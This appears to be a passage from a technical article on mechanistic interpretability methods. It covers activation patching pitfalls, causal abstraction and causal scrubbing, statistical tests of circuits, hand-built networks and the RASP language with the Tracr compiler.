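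Replacing an activation with a value from another real input can still produce a combination that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric argument for this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer has two activations that, on real inputs, always fall within a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible. If a researcher keeps the second activation from (0, 1) and takes the first from (1, 0), the result is (1, 1), which is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Only boxes with sides parallel to the activation axes rule this out, because only then can each activation vary independently of the others.

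Grant and colleagues also measured this divergence in three common methods for altering or reconstructing a model's activations. In each, the new activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other. Results from these methods can still be valid. If the next layer's weights multiply the unnatural part of an activation by zero, that part has no effect on the output. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless and contrast it with "pernicious" divergence, which activates pathways that real inputs leave inactive. Whether a divergence is harmless can depend on the claim being tested. A change that doesn't affect the final output might still alter an intermediate layer, which would matter if the claim were about that layer.

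Several controls reduce the damage. Zero ablation usually changes the length of the residual stream more than other ablations do, so Rushing and Nanda advise avoiding it. They also suggest path patching instead of ablating whole components. Repeating an ablation with several replacement values can help expose the damage. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural activations while training a method that searches for meaningful directions in a model. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing the method's accuracy. They regard the penalty as a first step because it reduces all divergence rather than targeting the pernicious kind.

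### The subspace patching illusion

Activation patching, unlike ablation, replaces an activation with a value meant to carry information from another input. The researcher then checks whether the output changes accordingly. Researchers can patch a whole component or only one direction in its activations, which is a weighted combination of the activation values. A direction might encode a single fact, such as whether the correct name comes first or second in a sentence.

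A patch along a direction can change the output as expected even though the model never uses that direction to do so. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs

0 × first value + 2 × second value + 1 × third value = x.

Only the third value carries x to the output. The first is disconnected, since the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant, since it is always 0 but would affect the output if it were not.

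Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, which gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and patches in the sum of the first two values from a run on 5. The patch raises the sum from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each value. The hidden values are now (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched the third value. The researcher might conclude that the first two values carry x through the network. But the patch changed the output by activating the dormant second value, and it did so only because the disconnected first value differed between the two runs.

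Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They chose the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads, because Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. They then used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by training, to look for one that encodes the order of the names. They tested this direction by patching between sentences with the names in opposite orders. A successful patch should give the wrong name the higher logit, which happens on average when the logit difference falls by more than 100%.

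| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |

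The direction in the MLP layer had a substantial effect, but most of that effect depended on activations that cannot influence the output by themselves. Patching the entire layer slightly strengthened the original answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Directions like the one in the MLP layer are easy to find in such layers because many hidden dimensions are disconnected from the output. This layer converts 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions disconnected. The researchers could find an effective direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

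Patching a single direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 XL could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the whole layer had almost no effect. A researcher who tested only the direction might wrongly conclude that the layer stores the fact.

The developers of DAS disputed this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) showed that removing the disconnected part can make a correct direction look illusory. In the tiny network, the correct direction is the third value, (0, 0, 1), which is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The first part has no effect on the output because 2 × −0.4 + 0.8 = 0. Patching from 5 into 1 along the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction loses 80% of its effect, more than the 71% that the MLP direction lost in GPT-2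 small.

Wu and colleagues also considered the effect in GPT-2 small too weak to need explaining. Only 4.2% of answers switched, compared with about 85% in some of their own work with DAS. They took this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the signal, so we shouldn't expect any single one to switch many answers. Three components with an effect of this size would be enough.

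The reply shows convincingly that removing the disconnected part is not a reliable test by itself. The result for the whole layer is harder to dismiss. Patching the whole layer gave it exactly the activations it has on the other sentence, and the model did not move towards the other answer. The layer might contain two signals that normally cancel out, and a patch along one direction would separate them. Makelov and colleagues accept this as an equivalent description of the mathematics, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair. On either description, the layer as a whole does not pass on the order of the names in normal operation.

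Patching the whole component is a useful control. Patching the residual stream is also safer, because everything earlier components contribute at that position must pass through it. Neither control shows that a direction encodes what the researcher thinks it does.

### Detecting success by the wrong route

In an ordinary trained model, nobody knows which patches work through a dormant pathway. Liu and Chen created cases where this could be known by adding hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 small to models with about 7 billion parameters. They used two tasks: choosing a verb that agrees with its subject ("The keys near the cabinet" requires "are") and choosing "he" or "she". Each pathway became active only when a signal exceeded its highest value on any of the test prompts, so it had no effect until an intervention pushed the activations beyond their normal range. After each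 successful patch, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off. If the model's answer changed back, the patch had worked through a hidden pathway instead of the model's usual one.

They first tested whether distance from normal activations could identify these patches. They scored each measure by the probability that it ranked a wrong-route success above a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. Two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the "he" or "she" task, and neither exceeded 0.62 on either task. The wrong-route patches were often closer to normal activations than the genuine ones. A small distance at the point of intervention is therefore weak evidence that a patch worked as intended.

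Liu and Chen's own test forces each MLP neuron downstream of the patch to stay within its range on normal runs that give the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score dropped to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Adjusting the combinations to resemble normal ones helped in some models and tasks but not in others, and Liu and Chen regard the problem of unusual combinations as unsolved.

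DAS readily exploited the planted pathways. On the "he" or "she" task, when the pathways pushed neurons outside their range, they accounted for more than half of the preference for the answer in 81–100% of DAS's successes. In GPT-2 small, penalizing unnatural activity later in the network cut that share from nearly all to under 5%. These figures do not measure how common the problem is, because Liu and Chen designed the pathways to have a strong effect.

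In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. This is some evidence that the problem is rare in practice, although the test can miss unusual combinations. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, DAS still found patches that worked on the verb task when the researchers barred it from the directions that carry the real signal, and about 30% of those successes depended on abnormal activity.

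### Disabling the transistors of a microprocessor

Even an ablation that controls for self-repair and damage may not reveal what a part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested methods from neuroscience on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and in early video game consoles. Engineers understand this chip completely, from its individual transistors to the units that store numbers and do arithmetic. It should also be easier to study than a brain, because it has only one type of transistor, it behaves the same way every time, and experimenters can remove any part cleanly.

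For "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording disabled each of a simulated chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 prevented all three games from starting. The other 385 mattered for only one or two of the games. Some were necessary for a single game, so a researcher who knew nothing about the chip might have mistaken one of them for a "Donkey Kong transistor".

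The chip's transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, so none is specific to a game. Suppose that only Donkey Kong uses a certain arithmetic instruction while starting up. Removing a transistor needed for that instruction would stop Donkey Kong and leave the other games running. The transistor is necessary for that game under those conditions, but the result depends on the three games as much as on the chip. It might not hold for a fourth game, or for a later stage of the same three.

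Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have been more informative if they could have isolated a single function, for example by making the processor repeat one arithmetic operation. In a neural network, too, a narrow task makes it easier to link a component to an operation, and testing the component on other tasks can show whether its role is more general than the first task suggested. Disabling larger units, such as the separate graphics chip, might also separate functions more clearly, but in their view locating a function is only the first step towards understanding how the system computes.

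## Testing the claimed algorithm by swapping activations

Activation patching can test what a component computes as well as whether it matters. If an explanation states what an activation represents, it also implies what the network should output when a researcher swaps in the activation from a different input.

### Interchange interventions

This kind of swap, called an interchange intervention, needs two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the component's activation, then runs the network on the base with the recorded activation in place of the normal one. They then run the claimed algorithm on the base, giving the matching variable the value it has when the algorithm runs on the source. If the explanation is right, the two outputs agree.

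Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs a + b + c. A researcher claims that it computes (a + b) + c, with one component holding the intermediate sum a + b. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. On the source input (4, 6, 9), the intermediate sum is 10. If the component's activation from the source run replaces its activation in the base run, the claimed algorithm gives 10 + 3 = 13. If the component held something else, the output would be different.

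| What the component holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| a | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| b | 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 |
| b + c | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| a + b + c | 19 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |

All six networks add correctly on every ordinary input, so no behavioural test could distinguish them. An ablation scored by accuracy would distinguish only the last one. Swapping activations also doesn't require knowing how the component encodes the sum. If it stores twice the sum, the swap carries over the doubled value and the later layers halve it as usual.

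One swap is weak evidence because different claims can imply the same output. With the source (4, 5, 6), the output would be 12 whether the component holds a + b or b + c. Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

### Causal abstraction

The theory behind this test is causal abstraction. It treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models, meaning sets of variables in which each variable depends on earlier ones and an experimenter can set any of them by hand. In the terms of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the network is the low-level model and the algorithm is the high-level one. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if there is a map τ from the network's states to the algorithm's states such that

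τ(network after an intervention) = algorithm after the matching intervention.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory and expressed many existing methods in its terms, including activation patching, path patching and DAS. For large networks, researchers look for approximate agreement between the network and the claimed algorithm.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under matching interventions does not by itself establish where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, requires the researcher to assign each variable its own non-overlapping set of neurons. But networks often spread one variable over many neurons, each of which also serves other purposes. Researchers therefore apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations, make the swap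 in the transformed coordinates, and convert the result back.

With earlier methods, researchers had to guess which alignments to test, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that a wrong guess could miss a structure that was there. DAS avoids much of the guessing by training the alignment map. But the training target is the output that the claimed algorithm predicts, so a high score may partly reflect what the map has learned.

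### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by making swaps that should change nothing, whereas researchers using interchange interventions usually predict a change in the output. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in 2022 in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. The researcher turns the explanation into a claim about which activations are equivalent, replaces each activation with a random equivalent one, and measures whether the model still performs as well.

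In the addition example, the component should hold 3 on the base input (1, 2, 3). The researcher can replace its activation with the one from any input where a + b = 3, such as (0, 3, 9), and the output should still be 6. If the component held a instead, the output would be 0 + 2 + 3 = 5. Components that are irrelevant under the explanation can take their activations from any input.

Causal scrubbing replaces activations inside the circuit as well as outside it, unlike ordinary resample ablation. Inside the circuit, it uses only replacements that should make no difference if the explanation is correct. It can therefore expose an explanation that names the right components but is wrong about what they do. Suppose a researcher claimed that the S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small pass on only the position of the repeated name. Causal scrubbing could then replace these heads' activations with ones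 from any sentence that has the repeated name in the same position, even if the names differ. Performance should fall, because Wang and colleagues found that the heads also pass on the name.

Some false explanations would still pass this test. If a researcher claimed that the component in the addition example holds a and b separately, the test would only swap activations between inputs with the same a and the same b. These swaps also preserve a + b, so performance would not drop even if the component held only the sum. In general, the more detail an explanation attributes to an activation, the fewer swaps it allows and the easier the test is to pass.

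Redwood Research's series of posts *Causal Scrubbing* uses the method to refine an account of how two small models work. One is a language model that continues repeated sequences, and the other decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced.

### Deciding whether a circuit passes

None of these methods specifies how high a score must be to be good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced scores with statistical tests that a circuit either passes or fails. These tests assess only the location claim, so their results would be the same whatever algorithm the circuit was supposed to carry out.

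They set three requirements:

- **Mechanism preservation.** The circuit alone should do as well as the full model. Let Δ be the circuit's score minus the model's score on one input. The circuit passes unless the data rule out |P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < 0.1, which means that the circuit beats the model on between 40% and 60% of inputs.
- **Mechanism localisation.** With the circuit disabled, the remaining network's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's. If the two still vary together from input to input, something outside the circuit carries information that matters for the task.
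- **Minimality.** The circuit should have no unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues removed each edge they tested and compared the effect with that of removing an edge from a random path they had added to the circuit. They counted an edge as unnecessary if they could reject the hypothesis that removing it mattered more than removing 90% of these random edges.

The first requirement differs from average faithfulness. A circuit that reached 99% of the model's score on every input would fail because it would never score higher than the model, but a circuit with large errors could pass if its scores were too high as often as they were too low.

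Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. A compiler called Tracr had hard-coded two of them by setting the transformers' weights, and researchers had discovered the other four in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Task | Preservation | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, first circuit | Reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, second circuit | Compute the proportion of "x" tokens | Pass | Pass | Pass |
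| Induction | Continue a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Name the next argument in the documentation of a Python function | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Name the indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Complete a date range with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two Tracr circuits meet all three requirements, but they come from networks far simpler than a language model. The induction and docstring circuits also come from toy transformers. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, IOI and greater-than, met none of the requirements. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

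A circuit can fail these tests and still be better than a random selection of the model's parts. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random subnetworks 90% the size of the whole model. Shi and colleagues also found that disabling any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than disabling a random set of edges of the same size from outside it.

The passes for preservation and localisation are weaker evidence than the failures. A circuit passes these two tests if the data don't reveal a fault, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a faulty circuit would pass.

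### Checking each step of the algorithm

Interchange-intervention accuracy and causal scrubbing both compare outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that neither method directly checks whether the network's intermediate states match the algorithm's. They propose four axioms that an explanation should satisfy, two about intermediate states and two about outputs.

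To apply them, a researcher divides the network and the algorithm into the same number of steps. Each step also needs two translations, α from activations to the algorithm's symbols and γ from symbols to activations.

| Axiom | Requirement at step i |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | After both have run from the input to step i, α converts the network's state into the algorithm's state |
| Component equivalence | If the algorithm performs only step i, starting from the network's translated state, the results match |
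| Prefix replaceability | If the algorithm replaces the network's first i steps, the network's output stays the same |
| Component replaceability | If the algorithm replaces only step i, the network's output stays the same |

Each axiom has an error rate ε, the share of inputs on which the match fails. Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε from test inputs and report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The prefix axioms are needed because errors can accumulate across steps. If each of ten steps fails on 5% of inputs, the whole sequence could fail on as many as 50%.

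The main test case was a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁", and up to five variables. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The transformer was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

Palumbo and colleagues propose that the network's first layer parses the formula into clauses, and that 34 MLP neurons in the second layer then evaluate the formula on the 32 possible assignments. Each neuron responds to its own combination of assignments, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

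The account of the first layer did well. Its translated states matched the parsed clauses on every test formula, ignoring the order of the two terms in a clause. Replacing the layer with the parser changed at most 4.2% of answers.

They compared two descriptions of the neurons. The simpler one lists assignments for each neuron and predicts that the neuron is active if any of those assignments satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which allow for cases where a satisfying assignment makes a neuron less active.

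| Description of the neurons | Error in predicting their states | Error in the output after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of assignments | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

A researcher who checked only outputs would have preferred the lists, although the lists predict the neurons' behaviour much less accurately. This is good evidence for checking intermediate states too. The low output errors also depended on a choice in γ. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 when converting symbols back into activations. Without this amplification, the output error rose to 13.5% for the lists and 24.9% for the trees.

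They also tested the Fourier-based explanation of the transformer that learned modular addition. The explanation matched the model on every test input when they counted two states of the second step as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream. When they instead compared values rounded to one decimal place, the error rate for that step's states was 100%. Applying the axioms therefore requires deciding which differences between states matter. The lenient choice let the explanation pass, but it also made the check of intermediate states depend on the output again, which the first two axioms were meant to avoid.

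### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Both of these networks were small and had only one task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make language models easier to explain by changing how they are trained. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

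They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 when everything else was mean-ablated. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right continuation. The nodes were individual neurons and single channels of attention heads or the residual stream, a much finer division than whole heads. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on the training data.

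The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal determines the output.

The circuits were also necessary. When Gao and colleagues ablated them, performance on the tasks collapsed.

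For another task, they tested the claimed algorithm by using it to predict errors. The model must decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. They claim that an attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and that a large average indicates a list within a list. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, and its errors closely followed the fall in the signal. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, either because they use a similar mechanism or because other mechanisms have the same weakness.

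The circuits do not meet the standard of causal scrubbing, which requires activations with the same claimed meaning to be interchangeable. This held only on some tasks. Causal scrubbing also requires that any node outside the circuit can take its value from any text in the training data. Gao and colleagues report that in early experiments this condition alone was "much harder to satisfy" than mean ablation. They don't consider the shortfall very serious, since they expect abnormal activations to harm performance far more often than help it. But if resampling a node outside the circuit disrupts the behaviour, that node can influence the answer in a way the explanation leaves out.

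Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt they will ever match the most capable models.

### When the alignment map does the computing

An interchange intervention can succeed even if the network never performs the claimed step. Consider a network that stores a, b and c in three neurons and adds them all at once in the next layer. A researcher who believes it computes (a + b) + c could define the intermediate sum as the first neuron plus the second. Copying both neurons from a run on (4, 6, 9) into a run on (1, 2, 3) gives 4 + 6 + 3 = 13, as predicted, even though the intermediate sum exists only in the researcher's definition. The same kind of test would also succeed for a + (b + c), so it does not identify a single algorithm.

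Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task, given some fairly weak assumptions:

- There are at most countably many inputs, as with text.
- Every layer retains enough information to distinguish all the inputs.
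- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The second and third assumptions explain why a match always exists. Since the activation identifies the input, a complicated enough map can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm. Since each output has an activation that produces it, the map can also turn the swapped values into an activation that gives the answer the algorithm predicts. A map that does both may contain the whole algorithm.

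Sutter and colleagues also showed that training can find such maps. They used the name task with Pythia language models and a simplified algorithm, whose one intermediate variable records whether the first or second name is repeated. With a non-linear map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map scored close to 100% at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

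The choice of map also affected where the variables appeared to be. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of inputs are both matching or both non-matching, a linear map worked much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with a non-linear map. Only the linear result would suggest that the variables are easiest to find early in the network.

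The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. For one of the three algorithms tested on the small network, accuracy stayed near 50% even with the non-linear map. On the name task, the maps worked on new sentences, but accuracy was low when those sentences contained names absent from the maps' training data. This suggests that the maps had memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a general signal for their order.

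### Restricting the map

The usual reply is to restrict the map. The original form of DAS allows only rotations and similar linear changes of coordinates. This can prevent the map from performing a complicated step itself, so if the swap works, the network is more likely to have done the computation.

The restriction to linear maps relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information along directions in their activations. This is plausible for transformers, because the weight matrices of attention heads and MLP layers can read a linearly encoded quantity directly. The experiments also give it some support, since accuracy with a linear map rose roughly as the Pythia model's own ability did. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have supplied some of the answer. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the hypothesis on this evidence,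 but acknowledge that they can't formally justify doing so. They also cite several studies in which networks encoded some information non-linearly.

A linear restriction offers little protection when the claimed step is linear, like addition. In the network that stores a, b and c separately, a rotation can isolate the direction that represents a + b. Swapping along that direction changes a and b from 1 and 2 to 4.5 and 5.5, which add up to 10, so the output is 13 as before. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports a similar problem in experiments, where linear maps combined causally unrelated features to imitate the claimed variable. A more flexible map could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

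*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares Sutter and colleagues' theorem to an older philosophical argument that almost any physical system can count as carrying out any computation if its states can be interpreted freely. Philosophers had hoped to block that argument by requiring the system's causal structure to match the computation's, but the theorem applies even with such a requirement.

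Other safeguards don't depend on linearity. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends assigning separate parts of the system to separate variables, checking for causal influences that the map omits, and intervening on several variables at once. It concludes that these measures reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. The results on the name task also suggest training the same kind of map on a network with random weights, to see how much of the score the map can produce by itself, and testing the map on inputs unlike those used to train it.

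A restriction on the map is best justified by evidence from outside the swap test, such as an analysis of how later layers use the activation, because choosing whichever map scores highest on the test would favour the most flexible one. But a very strict map may miss a variable that the network uses but encodes non-linearly.

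## Building a network by hand from the explanation

Swapping activations tests whether a trained network implements a claimed algorithm, but the result depends on how the researcher maps the network to the algorithm. In a construction test, the researcher builds a new network from the explanation. A flexible map can't make up for a step missing from the explanation, because the new network has to compute every step itself.

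### From an explanation to weights

Suppose a researcher claims that a small transformer adds numbers as people do on paper. It goes through the columns from right to left, adds the two digits in each, and carries a 1 whenever the total reaches 10. It outputs the answer in the same order, units first, and each digit it outputs becomes part of its input for the next. A construction test of this claim has five steps:

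1. Write the explanation as an algorithm, with a definite rule for every step.
2. Assign each step to a layer. Here, attention heads can bring together the two digits of a column, and MLP layers can do the arithmetic.
3. Set the weights so that each layer carries out its step.
4. Run the network on test inputs.
5. Compare its outputs, and if possible its intermediate activations, with those of the trained network.

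Writing the algorithm already exposes a gap, because the explanation leaves out how one column's carry reaches the next. With only one attention layer, the heads can read the original digits and the digits output so far, but not a carry that the network computed earlier. The network can work the carry out again, though. Let a and b be the digits of the previous column, z the digit the network output for it, and d = a + b − z. If that column produced a carry, d is 10, or 9 if the column had also received one. Otherwise d is 0 or −1. Two MLP neurons can convert d into the carry:

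carry = ReLU(d − 8) − ReLU(d − 9),

where ReLU(u) is u when u is positive and 0 when it isn't. The result is 1 when d is 9 or 10 and 0 when d is 0 or −1. The formula also fixes the weights. Both neurons multiply d by 1, they add the constants −8 and −9, and their outputs count with weights 1 and −1. For 47 + 85, the network would proceed as follows:

| Column | d from the previous column | Carry | Total | Digit output |
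|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | – | 0 | 7 + 5 = 12 | 2 |
| Tens | 7 + 5 − 2 = 10 | 1 | 4 + 8 + 1 = 13 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 8 − 3 = 9 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |

A similar pair of neurons can subtract 10 when the current total reaches 10. The network must then turn the resulting digit r into a logit for each possible digit k. Setting the logit to 2kr − k² works, because this equals r² − (k − r)², which is largest when k = r.

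The choice of test inputs matters as much as the choice of weights. Suppose the builder made a mistake that gives a wrong answer whenever a carry has to pass through three or more consecutive columns that each add up to 9. Adding two random ten-digit numbers requires this only about 0.3% of the time, so the network would still get about 99.7% of random sums right. To find the fault, the builder has to choose sums that need such a carry, such as 9,999,999,999 + 1.

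### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built an artificial version of the circuit that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters and ends in ten neurons, each responding to curves at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues report that these neurons respond most strongly to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels.

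According to the explanation, the network detects curves in stages. Early neurons respond to edges at particular angles. Later ones combine these into fragments of lines, then into lines and rough curves, and finally into full curves. At each stage, a neuron responds to simpler shapes that lie along the outline of the shape it detects, much as short straight strokes can trace an arc.

In the last stage, a 5 × 5 grid of weights links each early curve detector to each full one, and InceptionV1 applies the same grid at every location in the image. If the two detectors prefer similar orientations, the grid has strong positive weights in the shape of the curve, with zero or slightly negative weights around them, so the full detector becomes active when the early detector responds to a matching piece of curve at each point along the arc. If they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the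 arc are negative, so a curve bending the wrong way suppresses the full detector. The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation, so a builder who understands one detector can make the others by rotating its weights.

This regularity made it practical to set the weights by hand. The talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a reimplementation of hundreds of neurons across five layers, with a small Python program filling in the weights. In this "clean room" version, the builder worked from an understanding of the algorithm instead of copying the trained weights. Copied weights could have included parts of the mechanism that nobody understood, so the network might have worked even if the explanation was incomplete.

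Cammarata and colleagues compared the two versions by drawing synthetic curves and measuring how strongly the neurons responded to them. The artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, but they were less robust and did not cope with changes of colour and texture as the originals do.

This is better evidence than a match between two networks' final answers, because the researchers compared individual neurons over a range of stimuli. The artificial detectors had to reproduce how the response weakens as a curve turns away from the preferred angle. Olah and colleagues did not understand the role of many smaller weights in the natural circuit, and the artificial version suggests that plain curves can be detected without them. Those weights might help the natural neurons deal with colour and texture, which would fit the artificial version's weakness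 with both, but the comparison doesn't establish this.

In the talk, Olah presents the reimplementation as one answer to how the team could know it wasn't fooling itself. His other example is an ablation, in which removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. The ablation links the detector to a behaviour, but only the reimplementation required the team to specify how a detector computes its response.

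### RASP, a language for transformer algorithms

Setting weights one by one is slow, and an algorithm written for a person may use steps that a transformer cannot carry out. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) addressed the second problem in *Thinking Like Transformers* by designing RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a programming language in which each basic operation corresponds to part of a transformer.

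A RASP variable is a sequence with one value for each token position. Two variables are built in, the tokens themselves and their positions, which RASP counts from zero. For the input "hello", these are h, e, l, l, o and 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. A program creates new variables with three operations:

| Operation | Effect | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Elementwise | Applies the same function to the value at every position | MLP layer |
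| Select | Compares positions in pairs and marks the pairs that meet a condition | The attention weights of a head |
| Aggregate | Averages a variable over the marked positions | The output of that head |

Suppose a variable has the values 10, 20, 30. If the first position selects only itself, the second selects nothing, and the third selects the first two, then aggregating gives 10, 0, 15.

Weiss and colleagues wrote RASP programs for several tasks, including sorting, counting how often each token occurs, and recognising correctly nested brackets. Because each operation corresponds to a transformer component, a program sets an upper limit on how many layers and heads a transformer needs for the task, though a trained transformer could have found a method that requires fewer.

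### Compiling a program with Tracr

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) automated the rest of the procedure with Tracr, a compiler developed at Google DeepMind that converts a RASP program into the weights of a working transformer. Tracr first represents the program as a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then turns each elementwise operation into an MLP block and each select-and-aggregate pair into an attention head, places every block in a layer after the blocks it depends on, and fills in the weight matrices.

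Every variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of all other variables. A numerical variable needs one direction, and its value is the distance along that direction. A categorical variable, such as token identity, needs a separate direction for each possible value.

One of their examples is the program that Miller and colleagues also used, which computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". It has three lines:

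1. Set a variable called is_x to 1 at every "x" and to 0 elsewhere.
2. At each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average is_x over the selected positions.

On the input "x a c x", the compiled network produces these values:

| Token | is_x | Selected tokens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | x | 1/1 = 1 |
| a | 0 | x, a | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | x, a, c | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | x, a, c, x | 2/4 = 1/2 |

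The residual stream of this network has 14 dimensions. The input takes up 12 of them, and is_x and the output take up one each. An MLP layer reads the token directions and writes is_x, and the attention layer after it writes the fraction. Tracr's architecture alternates between attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, so the network has four layers, and the first and last do nothing.

An attention head converts scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Every position therefore gets some weight, so a head doesn't naturally compute an exact average over selected positions. Tracr gives selected positions a score of 1 and the others 0, then multiplies the scores by 100. A selected position then gets e¹⁰⁰ times the weight of an unselected one, so if three positions are selected, each gets a weight of almost exactly 1/3.

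A head's attention weights must sum to one, so even a position that selects no tokens has to put its weight somewhere. Tracr adds a special token to the start of every input and can give it a score of 1/2 before the multiplication. The start token then receives nearly all the weight if no other token is selected, and almost none otherwise.

### Steps that are harder than they sound

Some steps that take a few words to describe need more than one component. For example, a program can sort a list of distinct numbers by moving each one to the position that matches how many of the others are smaller. In the list 30, 10, 20, two numbers are smaller than 30, so 30 moves to position 2, counting from zero. An attention head can't count the smaller numbers by itself, because it computes averages rather than totals.

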